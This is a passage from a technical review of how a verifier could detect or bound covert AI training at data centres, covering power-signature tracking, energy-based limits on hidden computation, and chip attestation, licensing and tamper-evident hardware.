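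Lawful work at an AI company could cause the same problem. Servers that only process prompts, or that evaluate models in bulk overnight, may repeat the same operations at regular intervals. If the rules allow small training runs, the tracker would detect those too, and the verifier would need other evidence, such as energy totals, to judge their size.

Hardware can also make power draw oscillate regularly. On an A100, the chip's power controller caused an oscillation of 0.31 to 0.45 hertz whenever the load varied. This should matter less at a large site, because the controllers on different chips are not in step. With 10,000 chips, their combined oscillation should be only about 100 times that of one chip, while a synchronised training oscillation would be 10,000 times that of one chip. A verifier could also list the known oscillations of each site's equipment, as gravitational-wave researchers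 do for their detectors, but an operator who knew the list could disguise training by matching its rhythm to one of them.

### How far to trust the simulation

Ko and Zhu found that their simulated training power resembled public recordings and matched the experience of data-centre engineers. They could not compare it numerically with measurements from a large site because operators keep those private.

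The inference model has less support, since Kimpson and colleagues built it themselves and did not check it against measured power. In *From Servers to Sites*, Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal (2026) measured the power of individual A100 and H100 servers running inference and found that it closely followed the number of requests in progress. A GPU typically draws 80% to 90% of its rated maximum while it reads a prompt, and 40% to 60% while it generates an answer. These irregular changes fit the general shape of the inference model, but Wilkins and colleagues calculated their site-wide figures from individual servers instead of metering a whole site.

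The false-alarm rate is therefore the least certain of the main results. A verifier could set the threshold from recordings of the actual site, but those recordings would need the same protection against hidden training as Kimpson's reference recordings.

### Smoothing for ordinary reasons

Proposed grid limits give honest operators a reason to remove the rhythm the verifier looks for. They can do this by running throwaway calculations during the quiet phase of each iteration. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes software that detects within a few milliseconds when training pauses, and shows it keeping a GPU's power fairly steady on an artificial workload.

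Newer Nvidia chips can also hold their power above a set minimum. Choukse and colleagues measured this on an artificial load, then simulated its effect on their recording of a real training run. With the minimum at 90% of rated power, the simulated run used 10.5% more energy. Some variation would remain, because the chips can still briefly exceed their rated power.

Batteries and capacitors can also smooth the power draw, without wasting computation, by charging during the quiet phase and discharging during the busy one. *EasyRider* (2026) describes a rack power supply that spreads sudden changes in a commercial rack's power over thirty seconds or more. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) proposes a similar supply that would keep any training load within grid limits. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for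 AI* describes racks that combine a power cap, energy storage and deliberate extra work.

The most direct evidence that filler calculations can smooth out training's power pulses comes from Meta's 150-megawatt site, which has about 83,000 GB200s (Nvidia Blackwell chips). Ardestani and colleagues ran filler calculations continuously on a training cluster and reduced them when they interfered with the training. They report that the pulses were "completely mitigated", while the training slowed by less than 3%.

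Power swings small enough in megawatts to satisfy a grid operator might still be visible to a verifier's meter, because the tracker compares the rhythm with the other variation in the load. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, filtering out half the swing near the cadence had almost no effect on detection. Filtering out 90% or more reduced detection to between 45% and 63% in the middle of the frequency range. One of the eight disguises raised power during the quiet phase, much as filler calculations do, and the tracker detected every recording that used it.

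Ardestani and colleagues do not say how often they measured the power or how much variation remained at the training cadence, so it is impossible to tell whether the tracker would work on their cluster. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate enough energy storage to flatten the load completely. That much storage would remove the signal from the readings of a meter on the grid side.

If batteries smooth the power draw, the verifier can put a meter between the batteries and the chips, or meter the batteries themselves, which have to charge and discharge at the training cadence. Either meter can sit outside the racks if the batteries serve a whole building or row. But Choukse and colleagues consider the rack the best place for storage, which would require a meter inside each rack. Filler calculations are harder to get around because they smooth the chip's own power draw, so the power is already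 smooth on every cable. A site that runs only inference has less need for smoothing, but some of the newest racks have it built in, so finding it at such a site would be weak evidence that the operator is hiding anything.

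## How much hidden computation energy readings can rule out

An operator can smooth a site's power to remove the regular swings that training causes, but the chips still use energy for every operation. A verifier could therefore add up a site's energy use over a month and work out how much computation that energy could have powered. This method would suit rules that limit the number of operations, and the verifier would not need to recognise training.

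Baker and colleagues include estimating computation from power readings among three ways of doing compute accounting with off-chip sensors. The verifier would multiply the power at each moment by the number of operations the chips perform per joule, then add up the results over time. They call finding the number of operations per joule "not straightforward", but think a verifier might manage it with small errors for any one known workload.

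Engineers can already predict energy use well when they know what computation a job involves. In *TokenJoule*, Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2026) worked out how many calculations and memory transfers a language-model job needs and multiplied each by a published figure for the energy it uses. Their predictions of the energy that A100s used had average errors of 3.0% to 6.8%. A verifier has to infer the computation from the energy instead, and very different jobs can use the same amount. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much computation an operator could hide in that ambiguity.

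### What changes the energy of an operation

Part of a chip's power depends on its work and part does not:

P = r × F + P₀

F is the number of operations a second, and r is the energy that each one costs. P₀ is the overhead, which includes cooling, idle draw and the current that leaks through transistors. Engineers measure r in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule. Kimpson and colleagues split it into its physical causes:

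r = α × (C / N) × V²

When a circuit in the chip switches, it charges or discharges a small capacitance, which takes energy proportional to the square of the supply voltage V. The switching energy per operation is αCV²/N, where C is the total capacitance of the circuits, α is the share of it that switches in one clock cycle, and N is the number of operations the chip completes in that cycle. Clock speed is not in the formula because, at a fixed voltage, a chip that runs twice as fast uses twice the power and does twice the work. The operator controls all the factors in the formula, and a meter measures only their combined effect.

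The number format affects both C and N, since shorter numbers need smaller circuits and the chip can process more of them at once. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) found that an A100 performed 1.9 times as many operations per joule on 8-bit integers as on 16-bit numbers. On an H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, the ratio was 2.3.

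Data values change α because a circuit uses most of its energy when its inputs change, so multiplying the same number repeatedly takes less energy than multiplying varied ones. In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022) ran the same matrix multiplication on an A100 with two sets of data. The chip drew 239 watts when all the elements of each matrix were the same and 398 watts when they were random. The random version used 67% more power and ran 4% slower. A matrix that was half zeros drew as much power as a fully random one when the zeros were evenly mixed in. The paper also notes that a long calculation may start with matrices full of zeros and gradually fill them, so its power would rise although the chip was doing the same number of operations.

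*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) cites a similar 2024 experiment by Gregersen and colleagues, which found differences of nearly 40%. They ran it mainly on an A100 and repeated parts of it on three other GPU models.

A GPU can use more energy fetching data from memory than doing arithmetic. According to the figures that Karfakis and colleagues used, an A100 spends 0.70 pJ on a 16-bit operation in its matrix circuits and about 105 pJ on fetching one byte from its main memory. Fetching a single 16-bit number therefore takes as much energy as 300 operations. Matrix multiplication spreads that energy over many operations by reusing each number it fetches, but other work does not. Among language-model jobs on A100s with running times within 10% of each other, the energy per GPU differed by up to 6.6 times.

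Operators cannot set the voltage directly, as *Reducing Compute Waste in LLMs through Kernel-Level DVFS* (2026) explains, but they can set the clock speed, and the chip adjusts its voltage to match. A slower clock usually means a lower voltage and less energy per operation, but the job takes longer, so the overhead lasts longer too. *GreenLLM* (2025) varied a GPU's clock from 210 to 1,410 megahertz and found that the energy needed for the same work fell and then rose as the clock sped up.

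Overhead can use more energy than the work itself. *FCDC* (2026) reports that an Nvidia A40 used 20 to 1,800 times as much energy for one part of reading a prompt as estimated from arithmetic and memory traffic alone. The difference is mainly because the estimate left out baseline power. The card draws about 70 watts when idle.

Even the number of operations depends on which ones are counted. A meter responds to every operation the chip performs, including calculations repeated to save memory and calculations on zeros added to fill out a block of data. When Karfakis and colleagues had an A100 generate text in small batches, it performed up to 64 times as many matrix operations as the task needed. Kimpson and colleagues count every operation, useful or not.

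### An energy limit and a capacity limit

Kimpson and colleagues assume the verifier has a perfect meter that the operator can't tamper with, and knows that the declared work really ran. A meter can't confirm that the work ran, so the verifier would need a separate check, such as re-running part of it. The operator controls everything else, including the clock speed and the data.

β is the largest amount of hidden computation that the verifier cannot rule out, divided by the most computation the chip could do in the same period in the declared number format. If β is 0.1, the operator might have hidden up to a tenth of that maximum. β can be more than 1 because hidden work may use a faster format than declared work.

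Suppose the operator declares C_dec operations, and an honest operation costs between r_low and r_high. The verifier has to allow for the most expensive honest case, so it can raise an alarm only if the total energy E is above this level:

E > r_high × C_dec + highest possible overhead

If the declared work was in fact as cheap as possible and the overhead as low as possible, some of that allowance is left over. Let ΔE₀ be the difference between the highest and lowest overhead energy, and r_hid the lowest cost of a hidden operation. The number of hidden operations that the unused allowance could pay for is:

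C_hid = [(r_high − r_low) × C_dec + ΔE₀] / r_hid

To turn this into a fraction of the chip's capacity, let h be the declared work as a share of that capacity, F_max the chip's peak speed in the declared format, and ΔP₀ the uncertainty about overhead in watts. The energy limit is then:

β_energy = h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hid + ΔP₀ / (r_hid × F_max)

The first term grows with h, because more declared work means more uncertainty about its cost.

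Hidden work also needs time on the chip. The declared work takes up at least a fraction h of the period, which leaves at most 1 − h. If γ is the chip's peak speed in the hidden format divided by its peak speed in the declared format, the capacity limit is:

β_capacity = (1 − h) × γ

Hidden work has to satisfy both limits, so β is the smaller of the two. The energy limit rises with the amount of declared work and the capacity limit falls. The operator chooses how much work to declare, so the verifier can rely only on the worst case, which is where the two limits cross. If s is the part of the energy limit that multiplies h, and b is the part that does not, they cross at:

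h* = (γ − b) / (s + γ)

β* = γ × (s + b) / (s + γ)

### Measuring the costs on an A100

The bound depends on a few values for energy use, which Kimpson and colleagues measured on A100s. To find how much energy declared work can use per operation, they multiplied 2,048 × 2,048 matrices back to back for about 1.5 seconds and divided the energy used by the number of operations, about 17 billion per multiplication.

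They did this for 60 combinations of five number formats, six data patterns and two memory arrangements. The data patterns ranged from all zeros to a checkerboard that flipped every bit at every step. In one memory arrangement, the chip kept reusing matrices small enough to stay in its cache, and in the other it kept fetching new ones from main memory.

Energy use ranged from 0.786 pJ to 19.5 pJ per operation across the combinations, a factor of about 25. Number format typically changed it by a factor of 13.5, data by 1.88 and memory arrangement by only 1.04, though memory arrangement would matter more in a job that used memory more heavily. The researchers assumed that the verifier could confirm the format of the declared work, so they used only the results for ordinary 16-bit numbers, which ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 pJ.

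The overhead ranged from 62.9 to 96.2 watts across five measured states, including a chip with no program loaded and a chip that had just finished heavy work. The highest reading fell to 76.5 watts as the chip settled, but an operator could keep a chip in the higher-overhead state and the verifier could not tell. Allowing for a 5% meter error at both ends widens the range to 59.8 to 101.0 watts, a span of 41.2 watts.

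For hidden work, they measured the energy that each additional operation adds. In each ten-second test, they ran a fixed amount of 16-bit work and a varying amount of extra 8-bit work on zeros, then left the chip idle. Each extra operation added 0.53 pJ, and they used 0.51 pJ, the lower end of the statistical uncertainty. Dividing the total energy by the number of operations would have given a figure about 0.26 pJ higher, because it would have included power that the chip draws anyway. The verifier would then have underestimated how much computation the spare energy could support.

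### Where the two limits cross

The A100's peak speed is 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit integers, so γ is 2. Putting the measured costs into the formulas gives:

| Declared work, as a share of capacity | Energy limit | Capacity limit | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 70% | 1.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
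| 100% | 2.39 | 0 | 0 |

The worst case is a chip whose declared work takes up 42% of its capacity, or about 131 trillion operations a second. This work would use 144 watts at 1.10 pJ per operation and 287 watts at 2.19 pJ. The verifier has to accept either figure, so the difference of 143 watts could go to hidden work, and uncertainty about overhead raises this to 184 watts. At 0.51 pJ per operation, 184 watts would power about 361 trillion hidden operations a second. The chip also has enough time for them, since running at 624 trillion operations a second in the 58% of its time that is free would average about 361 trillion a second. Dividing 361 trillion by the peak of 312 trillion gives a β of 1.16.

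A verifier who knows the number format and has a perfect power meter therefore cannot rule out more hidden computation than the chip could perform doing only 16-bit work. In a test on another A100, at least 0.41 could be hidden without setting off the alarm.

The formula uses the chip's advertised peak speeds, which explains part of the gap between 0.41 and 1.16. The test programs reached only 247 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 308 trillion on 8-bit integers. Using these measured speeds, γ is 1.25 and the worst case falls to 0.91.

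If the verifier could assume that hidden work also used 16-bit numbers, the worst case would fall to 0.66. Kimpson and colleagues think this assumption is reasonable when the concern is secret training of a leading model, since 8-bit integers are not a practical format for that. It would not cover an operator who hid inference, which often uses 8-bit integers.

### What further checks achieve

The verifier can reduce β by learning more about the declared work or by ruling out some kinds of hidden work. Kimpson and colleagues added such checks one at a time, each relying on all the ones before it:

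| Added check or assumption | What it changes | β |
|---|---|---|
| Number format of declared work confirmed | Declared work costs 1.10 to 2.19 pJ | 1.16 |
| Clock speed and memory use observed | Removes their effect on declared cost | Not calculated |
| Declared work re-run on the verifier's hardware | Uncertainty in declared cost falls to 0.05 pJ | 0.34 |
| Hidden work limited to measured language-model blocks | Hidden work costs at least 2.53 pJ | 0.071 |
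| Overhead limited to that of a chip in use | Overhead uncertainty falls to 31.3 watts | 0.059 |

When the verifier re-runs the declared work on the real data, it measures the energy the work uses, so it no longer has to allow for the least and most energy that the operator's data might have required. The measurement applies to the operator's chips only if both sets of hardware use nearly the same energy for the same work. Kimpson and colleagues repeated their measurements on three more A100s, and the energy use agreed to within 2% to 3%. They allowed for a difference of 0.05 pJ per operation, which gives a β of 0.34. With a difference of 0.2 pJ, which they use to represent hardware from another manufacturer, β would be about 0.54.

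Other measurements suggest that chips of one model can differ more than this. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) reports notable differences between individual H100s and H200s under power limits. Sinha and colleagues found that speed varied by 8% on average among GPUs of the same model in the same cluster. They did not report energy, but if two chips draw the same power, an 8% difference in speed means a difference of about 8% in energy per operation. On an A100, 8% of the declared energy per operation would be between 0.09 and 0.18 pJ, well above the 0.05 pJ that Kimpson and colleagues allowed. Bhalachandra and colleagues found differences in power of less than 2%, but they compared only three of the 1,536 GPU nodes in a supercomputer.

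The next reduction, from 0.34 to 0.071, assumes that the hidden work is useful. The figure of 0.51 pJ comes from multiplying zeros, which produces nothing useful. Kimpson and colleagues therefore measured a transformer block, the repeating unit of a language model, using weights from the trained model Pythia-6.9B and data from real text. Most of its operations used 8-bit integers and the rest used 16-bit numbers. The two versions they tested used 2.54 and 3.21 pJ per operation, so the same spare energy would be enough for about a fifth as many operations as before.

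The verifier cannot confirm this assumption with a meter. Kimpson and colleagues do not claim that all useful computation uses at least 2.53 pJ, and an operator might find work that uses less. They also ran the block only forwards, as in inference, and did not measure the energy of a training step, although limits on training are a main reason for wanting the estimate.

A chip doing declared work must have a program loaded, so the last step leaves out readings from chips without a program and its data in memory. This raised the lowest overhead from 62.9 to 73.4 watts. Overhead still accounts for about 70% of the final β. If the verifier could read the overhead directly through a channel it trusted, only the meter error would remain, and β would fall to about 0.030.

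### Why the clock speed comes first

Every value of β in the table after the first depends on the verifier knowing the operator's clock speed. When the verifier re-runs the declared work, it measures the energy used at its own clock speed and voltage, which may differ from the operator's. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that the voltage can vary by about 10% in either direction, which changes the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5. If the clock speed is unknown, this uncertainty replaces the one that re-running removed, and β stays at about 1.

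Three ways to find the clock speed have been suggested, and none is ready to deploy. The chip could report it in a form the operator can't falsify, but the counters in current chips pass through the operator's software. The site could lock its clocks at an agreed speed, but the verifier would need to know that the locks were working. An antenna beside the rack might also pick up the clock, because a switching circuit emits radio waves at its switching frequency and multiples of it. Once the verifier knew the clock speed, it could look up the voltage the chip uses at that speed.

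An antenna would keep the evidence outside the operator's control, but nobody has shown that one can read the clock speeds of individual GPUs in a crowded rack. The computing centre that Kimpson and colleagues used did not let them change the clock speed, so they could not measure its effect, and the table has no value of β for that step.

### Where the estimate may be wrong

Some of the simplifications make β too large. The formula assumes that the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work all use as little energy as possible at the same time, but the researchers did not find a schedule that achieves this. They also used only the total energy. A detailed record of power over time might exclude some possibilities that the total leaves open, because chips can't change their power arbitrarily quickly and an operator may have declared a timetable for its work.

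Other simplifications make β too small. During the tests of declared work, the A100's clock stayed between 1,335 and 1,410 megahertz, while a real operator could choose from a much wider range. The energy used by declared work therefore probably varies more widely than 1.10 to 2.19 pJ, and hidden work might use less than 0.51 pJ. The worst case for a verifier with only a meter and the declared format could then be above 1.16.

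Kimpson and colleagues also took their energy readings from the A100's own counter, which they trusted for a laboratory test. Nvidia publishes no accuracy figure for this counter, so they borrowed a 5% tolerance from the documentation for much older GPUs. An external meter would have its own errors and would also record power conversion losses and cooling energy, adding to the uncertainty about overhead that already accounts for most of the lowest β.

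All the figures apply to one GPU model, the A100, with one driver version in one computing centre. The formula would work for other chips, but a verifier would have to measure energy use again for each chip model. The A100 is also two generations older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

The researchers do not extend the formula to a site with many chips, where the operator can also choose how to divide the declared work among them. In an example from Baker and colleagues, one server used enough energy for either 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, and another used enough for either 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator could declare 100 operations of A on the first server and 100 of B on the second, when the first had really done 200 of B and the second 200 of A. To prevent this, the verifier could accept only declarations that assign each job to a server that does it efficiently.

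Even a small β can allow a large amount of hidden computation at a big site. If the lowest figure, 0.059, applied to each of 10,000 A100s, the hidden work could equal the full output of 590 of them. At peak speed, 590 A100s would take about two months to perform 10^24 operations, the limit on training runs in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty.

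## Security features built into AI chips

A verifier could narrow its estimate of hidden computation if it could trust each chip's report of its clock speed and number format. If the chip signed its readings with a secret key before sending them, the verifier could detect any later change. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips already sign reports about their identity and firmware, mainly for customers who rent them from cloud companies. Researchers have proposed extending this technology to check or enforce rules on AI training, and call the resulting features hardware-enabled mechanisms.

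### How a chip proves its identity and state

In remote attestation, a device sends signed evidence about itself to someone who can't examine it in person. For Nvidia's H100, the process begins during manufacture, when the company fuses secret keys into each chip, as Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of 20 such mechanisms and related controls. Nvidia also issues a certificate that links the chip's public key to a genuine Nvidia product.

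When the chip starts up, it checks that Nvidia has signed its firmware. It also takes measurements, which are hashes of the software and settings it has loaded. A verifier then sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs a report containing this number and the measurements.

The verifier checks that the signature is valid, that the random number is the one it sent, and that the measurements match the reference values Nvidia signs and publishes for approved software. It also checks the certificate's status, which can be valid, expired, invalid or revoked, according to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*. Nvidia could revoke a certificate after learning that someone had copied the chip's key.

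If an operator alters the firmware so that the chip under-reports its power use, the firmware's hash no longer matches the reference value. Editing the hash in the report invalidates the signature, and a genuine report from last week would contain the wrong random number. To pass the check, the operator would need to steal the signing key or find a flaw in the approved firmware.

A match shows which version of the software is running, but the verifier still has to know whether that version is trustworthy. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, recommends independent audits and a public log of released software, because a hash means little unless someone has examined the code. Even a specialist may be unsure what a measurement covers. A developer who had worked out the whole exchange for Nvidia's Hopper chips asked about this on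 Nvidia's forum, in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*

### What Nvidia's reports prove

Intel (2026) publishes a sample result for Blackwell GPUs. It lists each chip's model, unique identifier, and driver and start-up firmware versions. It also shows that secure start-up was on, debugging was off, and the signature, certificates and random number passed their checks. One field gives a pass or fail for the whole group, which can contain up to eight GPUs.

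The sample has no field for location, although the standard format it uses allows one. Nvidia collects the IP address of whoever contacts its checking service, but an operator can route a request through another country. The sample also doesn't include a count of the operations the chip has performed, a description of the program it is running or a list of the other chips working on the same job. It therefore proves only that a genuine chip with approved firmware answered the challenge, and that chip could be training a model or sitting idle.

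Nvidia has begun to extend attestation beyond GPUs. Its *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers recent network cards and a switch that links GPUs. This coverage could eventually help a verifier check how a cluster is connected.

The result also depends on Nvidia's honesty. Intel's service can check the evidence locally, but it still gets the reference values and certificate status from Nvidia. This may be acceptable to a company renting chips, but it would not be to a government that suspects Nvidia of working with a rival government.

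### The server around the chip

Nvidia's signed reports are part of confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted or isolated while a machine processes it, so that even the machine's administrator can't read it. The protected area is called a trusted execution environment (TEE). According to Intel's documentation, a GPU can't provide a complete TEE on its own and relies on a protected area in the server's main processor.

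In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, a physical attack that used inexpensive equipment to recover attestation keys from up-to-date Intel and AMD servers and could also undermine the protection of Nvidia GPUs. Intel and AMD responded that their products were not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) notes that Nvidia did not claim its confidential computing was secure against sophisticated physical tampering. That may be acceptable to a cloud customer who trusts the provider to guard the building. In compute verification, however, the operator has the server and may be the attacker. With stolen keys, the operator could make false reports look genuine, so the verifier would need some way to protect or inspect the hardware.

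### A signed claim about a training run

Attestation could support claims about training if a program inside the protected area recorded the run. In *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, Asokan describes two research systems that do this. Laminator works on small models in a protected area of an Intel processor. PAL\*M handles language models and uses an H100 for the calculations.

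Suppose a developer declares that it trained a model with 8 billion weights on one billion tokens of text, going through the text once. The protected program trains the model and produces a signed report with these entries:

| Entry in the report | What the verifier compares it with |
|---|---|
| Hash of the training data | Hash of the data the developer declared |
| Hash of the model design and training settings | Hash of the declared design and settings |
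| Hash of the finished model | Hash of the model the developer submitted |
| The GPU's own signed report | Nvidia's reference values |

If every entry matches, the verifier can estimate the computation from the declared settings. For each token, the forward pass takes about two operations per weight (a multiplication and an addition), and the backward pass takes about four. The total is 6 × 8 billion × 1 billion, or about 4.8 × 10^19 operations. This is about 1/200 of the 10^22 operations at which the draft treaty would require approval and monitoring.

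The verifier needs only the hashes for most of this check, so the developer can keep the weights private. If the rules also restrict the content of the training data, a second protected program can examine the data and sign the result.

Large datasets complicate the process because they usually stay on disk, outside the protected area, where someone could change them after the program had checked them. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record as it reads it, using a method that gives the same final value whatever order the records are read in. This added 5.66% to training time, compared with 0.01% when the data fitted in protected memory. Some dataset checks took 60% to 70% longer, but the developer would do them only once per dataset. The main alternative, a purely mathematical proof that needs no trusted hardware, has taken about 15 minutes for each training iteration.

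The largest model Asokan lists for PAL\*M has 8 billion weights, far fewer than the models that concern treaty designers. The signed report also covers only the run the developer chose to record. Petrie and Aarne point out that a TEE does not stop the developer from running other software without recording it. The verifier would still have to account for the rest of the chip's time or require that the chip run only software that produces a record.

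### Proposals for stronger mechanisms

The proposals differ mainly in whether they only provide evidence or can also stop a chip from working, and in who controls that power. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, suggests doing both. Users would make verifiable claims about their work, and chips would need operating licences renewed by the manufacturer or a regulator. A hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip would block the chip unless its firmware and any required licence were up to date.

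CNAS argues that much of the technology is already in everyday use. Similar features stop unauthorised apps from running on iPhones and let Google check the chips in its data centres. CNAS proposes starting with firmware updates on exported chips, then making tampering evident to inspectors, and eventually making it very difficult. It estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to provide adequate hardware security.

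A 2024 report by Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, focuses on two limits. A "fixed set" would let chips communicate quickly only with other chips in an approved group. "Offline licensing" would let a chip do a certain amount of work before it needed a new licence, without a permanent connection to the licence provider. O'Gara and colleagues, drawing on an August 2024 workshop of hardware, AI and policy researchers, discuss these limits alongside having chips report their workload and location. They present all of these as options for governments and describe the unsolved problems with each.

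*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general system, flexHEG. Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a small "guarantee processor" that could read the data and instructions entering and leaving the chip. The processor's rules would be programmable, so a government could use the same hardware for a limit on training, a safety test or a location check. The chip's owner could control the rules, or any change could require the agreement of several states. The design would be open for inspection.

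*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls flexHEGs "conceptual" and recommends developing offline licensing and fixed sets in parallel. Both are simpler, less general limits that would not depend on flexHEGs being finished.

### Meters and licences

A licence needs a meter, a rule for when the allowance runs out and a way to restrict the chip. O'Gara and colleagues list several possible meters, including clock cycles, arithmetic operations, energy and data transfers. Petrie prefers clock cycles because they are relatively easy to count and hard to tamper with. But a cycle count gives only an upper limit on the computation done, since a chip can do much less work in a cycle than its maximum.

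If a regulator issued a licence for 10^15 clock cycles, a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use it up in about eight days. The regulator signs the licence to prevent forgery, and the chip checks the signature with a public key in memory that the operator can't alter. The licence also names one chip and has a higher serial number than the last one, so the operator can't use it on another chip or use it twice.

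RAND's version of chip licensing would cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance. Intel already sells a product that requires a licence to unlock certain chip features. A governance licence would need stronger protection because an operator might gain much more by defeating it.

H100s already count operations, memory accesses and data sent between chips. Adapting these counters would be the cheapest way to build a meter, but Ansari considers it the weakest against a dishonest operator, because firmware can access the counters and Nvidia designed them for finding faults. The flexHEG design instead puts the meter in a separate processor, and everything the chip sends or receives would pass through it. Nobody has published measurements of how much this would slow the chip.

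A determined attacker might still disable a single security component, so *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each checking for authorisation and controlling an essential circuit. Ansari says each block has about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. Ansari doubts that such small blocks have room for adequate defences against electrical and other physical attacks.

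An on-off switch can't partly limit a chip, which is a drawback when the chip normally does lawful work. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) proposes hardware that can slow AI work by varying amounts when needed.

### Limits on linking chips

Limiting fast data exchange between chips could prevent large training runs without restricting small ones. One approach would fix the group of connected chips in advance, but chips in large clusters often fail, so the operator would need a secure way to replace them. O'Gara and colleagues describe an alternative in which each chip checks the identity of the chips it communicates with, and a regulator can raise or lower the number allowed.

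Encryption could enforce either limit. Chips would encrypt everything they sent, and only chips with the right key could use it. The H100 already has circuits for encrypting the data it sends to the server, but it would probably need more of them to protect the direct links between GPUs.

O'Gara and colleagues warn that this approach could fail if even a few compromised devices carry averaged gradients between groups that are supposed to be separate. Better training methods are also reducing the need for fast links. Developers have already used ordinary internet connections to train models with up to 10 billion weights across several continents.

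One proposal, from a US request for public comment, would limit communication outside the approved group to less than 1 gigabyte a second. A recent Nvidia network card can carry 100 gigabytes a second. But Ansari cites research suggesting that large-scale training can work with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, so even this limit might not prevent such training.

### Showing that someone has tampered

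All these mechanisms rely on the operator being unable to open the hardware undetected. A tamper-evident enclosure shows visible or measurable traces of a break-in. A tamper-responsive one also responds to the break-in, for example by erasing the chip's keys or permanently disabling it.

Petrie and Aarne think tamper evidence is enough for checking past work if inspectors can examine the devices. A promise about future work needs a stronger response to tampering, since a state that no longer cared about being caught could break the enclosure and use the chips freely. The seals and cameras that nuclear inspectors use could be a relatively simple starting point. Some old seals can apparently be defeated, but it would be difficult to defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's chips without anyone noticing.

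An enclosure could also have its own hardware fingerprint, such as the electrical properties of a fine conductive mesh in its walls. Breaking the mesh would change the fingerprint and destroy the key the chip derived from it. However, reading the fingerprint may take seconds, while an active sensor can respond in milliseconds.

Secure enclosures for small cryptographic devices have existed for decades. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne reported that four products from IBM and Private Machines had the highest rating under the US government's FIPS 140 standard. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne say that adapting this technology to AI chips would require enclosures that fit different server designs and can remove much more heat.

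False alarms become expensive at scale. If each of a cluster's 10,000 enclosures had one false alarm every 100 years, the operator would lose about two chips a week. The Trusted Computing Group similarly warns that a faulty attestation signal could lead an operator to scrap working machines worth millions.

### What exists and what remains a design

Ansari rates the mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. The ratings are from April 2026 and depend on the security required. The table combines these ratings with the state of the technology.

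| Mechanism | What exists | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Signed reports of identity and firmware | Nvidia products | Near-term if based on commercial products; needs research to resist states |
| Signed record of training | Research prototypes for small models | Requires research |
| Tamper-resistant operation meter | Ordinary counters on chips, designs for a secure meter | Requires research |
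| Offline licensing | A similar commercial Intel product, designs for AI chips | Requires research |
| Limits on links between chips | Designs | Speculative when built into chips |
| FlexHEG | A prototype that measures power, designs for the full system | Requires research |
| Off-switches throughout a chip | Designs | Requires research |

Enclosures have no rating of their own. In July 2026, *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* still described enforcement mechanisms as largely policy proposals.

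Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms most useful for a treaty are the least developed. Existing estimates are that development would take 18 months to four years, and that the new chips would need another four years to become common. If a programme began in late 2026, the chips would be common between about 2032 and 2034. By then, more countries may be able to make advanced chips, and some may refuse to include the mechanisms.

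Using a different method, Petrie and Aarne reach a similar range. They estimate that hardware built into new chips would displace older chips in leading AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer begins serious work. They wanted flexHEG ready by 2027, so they favour adding it to existing servers, perhaps by replacing the network card. This would be quicker, but an attacker might find it easier to separate the added component from the GPU.

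Ansari argues that a security mechanism doesn't have to be impossible to defeat, but it should cost a company or criminal group more to get round the rules than to obey them. A state with a specialist laboratory could probably alter a few chips, but altering thousands one at a time would be impractical, and inspectors might find some of the altered chips. A flaw that the state inserted at the factory would be more serious because it could affect every chip in a production run.

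### Objections and replies

The objection to backdoors in location checks applies even more to mechanisms that can disable a chip. CNAS replies that verification doesn't require secret monitoring, because the user can choose what to prove and a trusted execution environment can protect the underlying data. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the whole design so that outsiders can inspect it.

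Publishing a design does not prove that a factory followed it. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) finds that no single technique protects well enough against tampering during design and manufacture. Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing randomly chosen chips with the published design, or using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and accepting a decision when two agree. These checks would make a hidden flaw harder to introduce, but would require more hardware and inspections.

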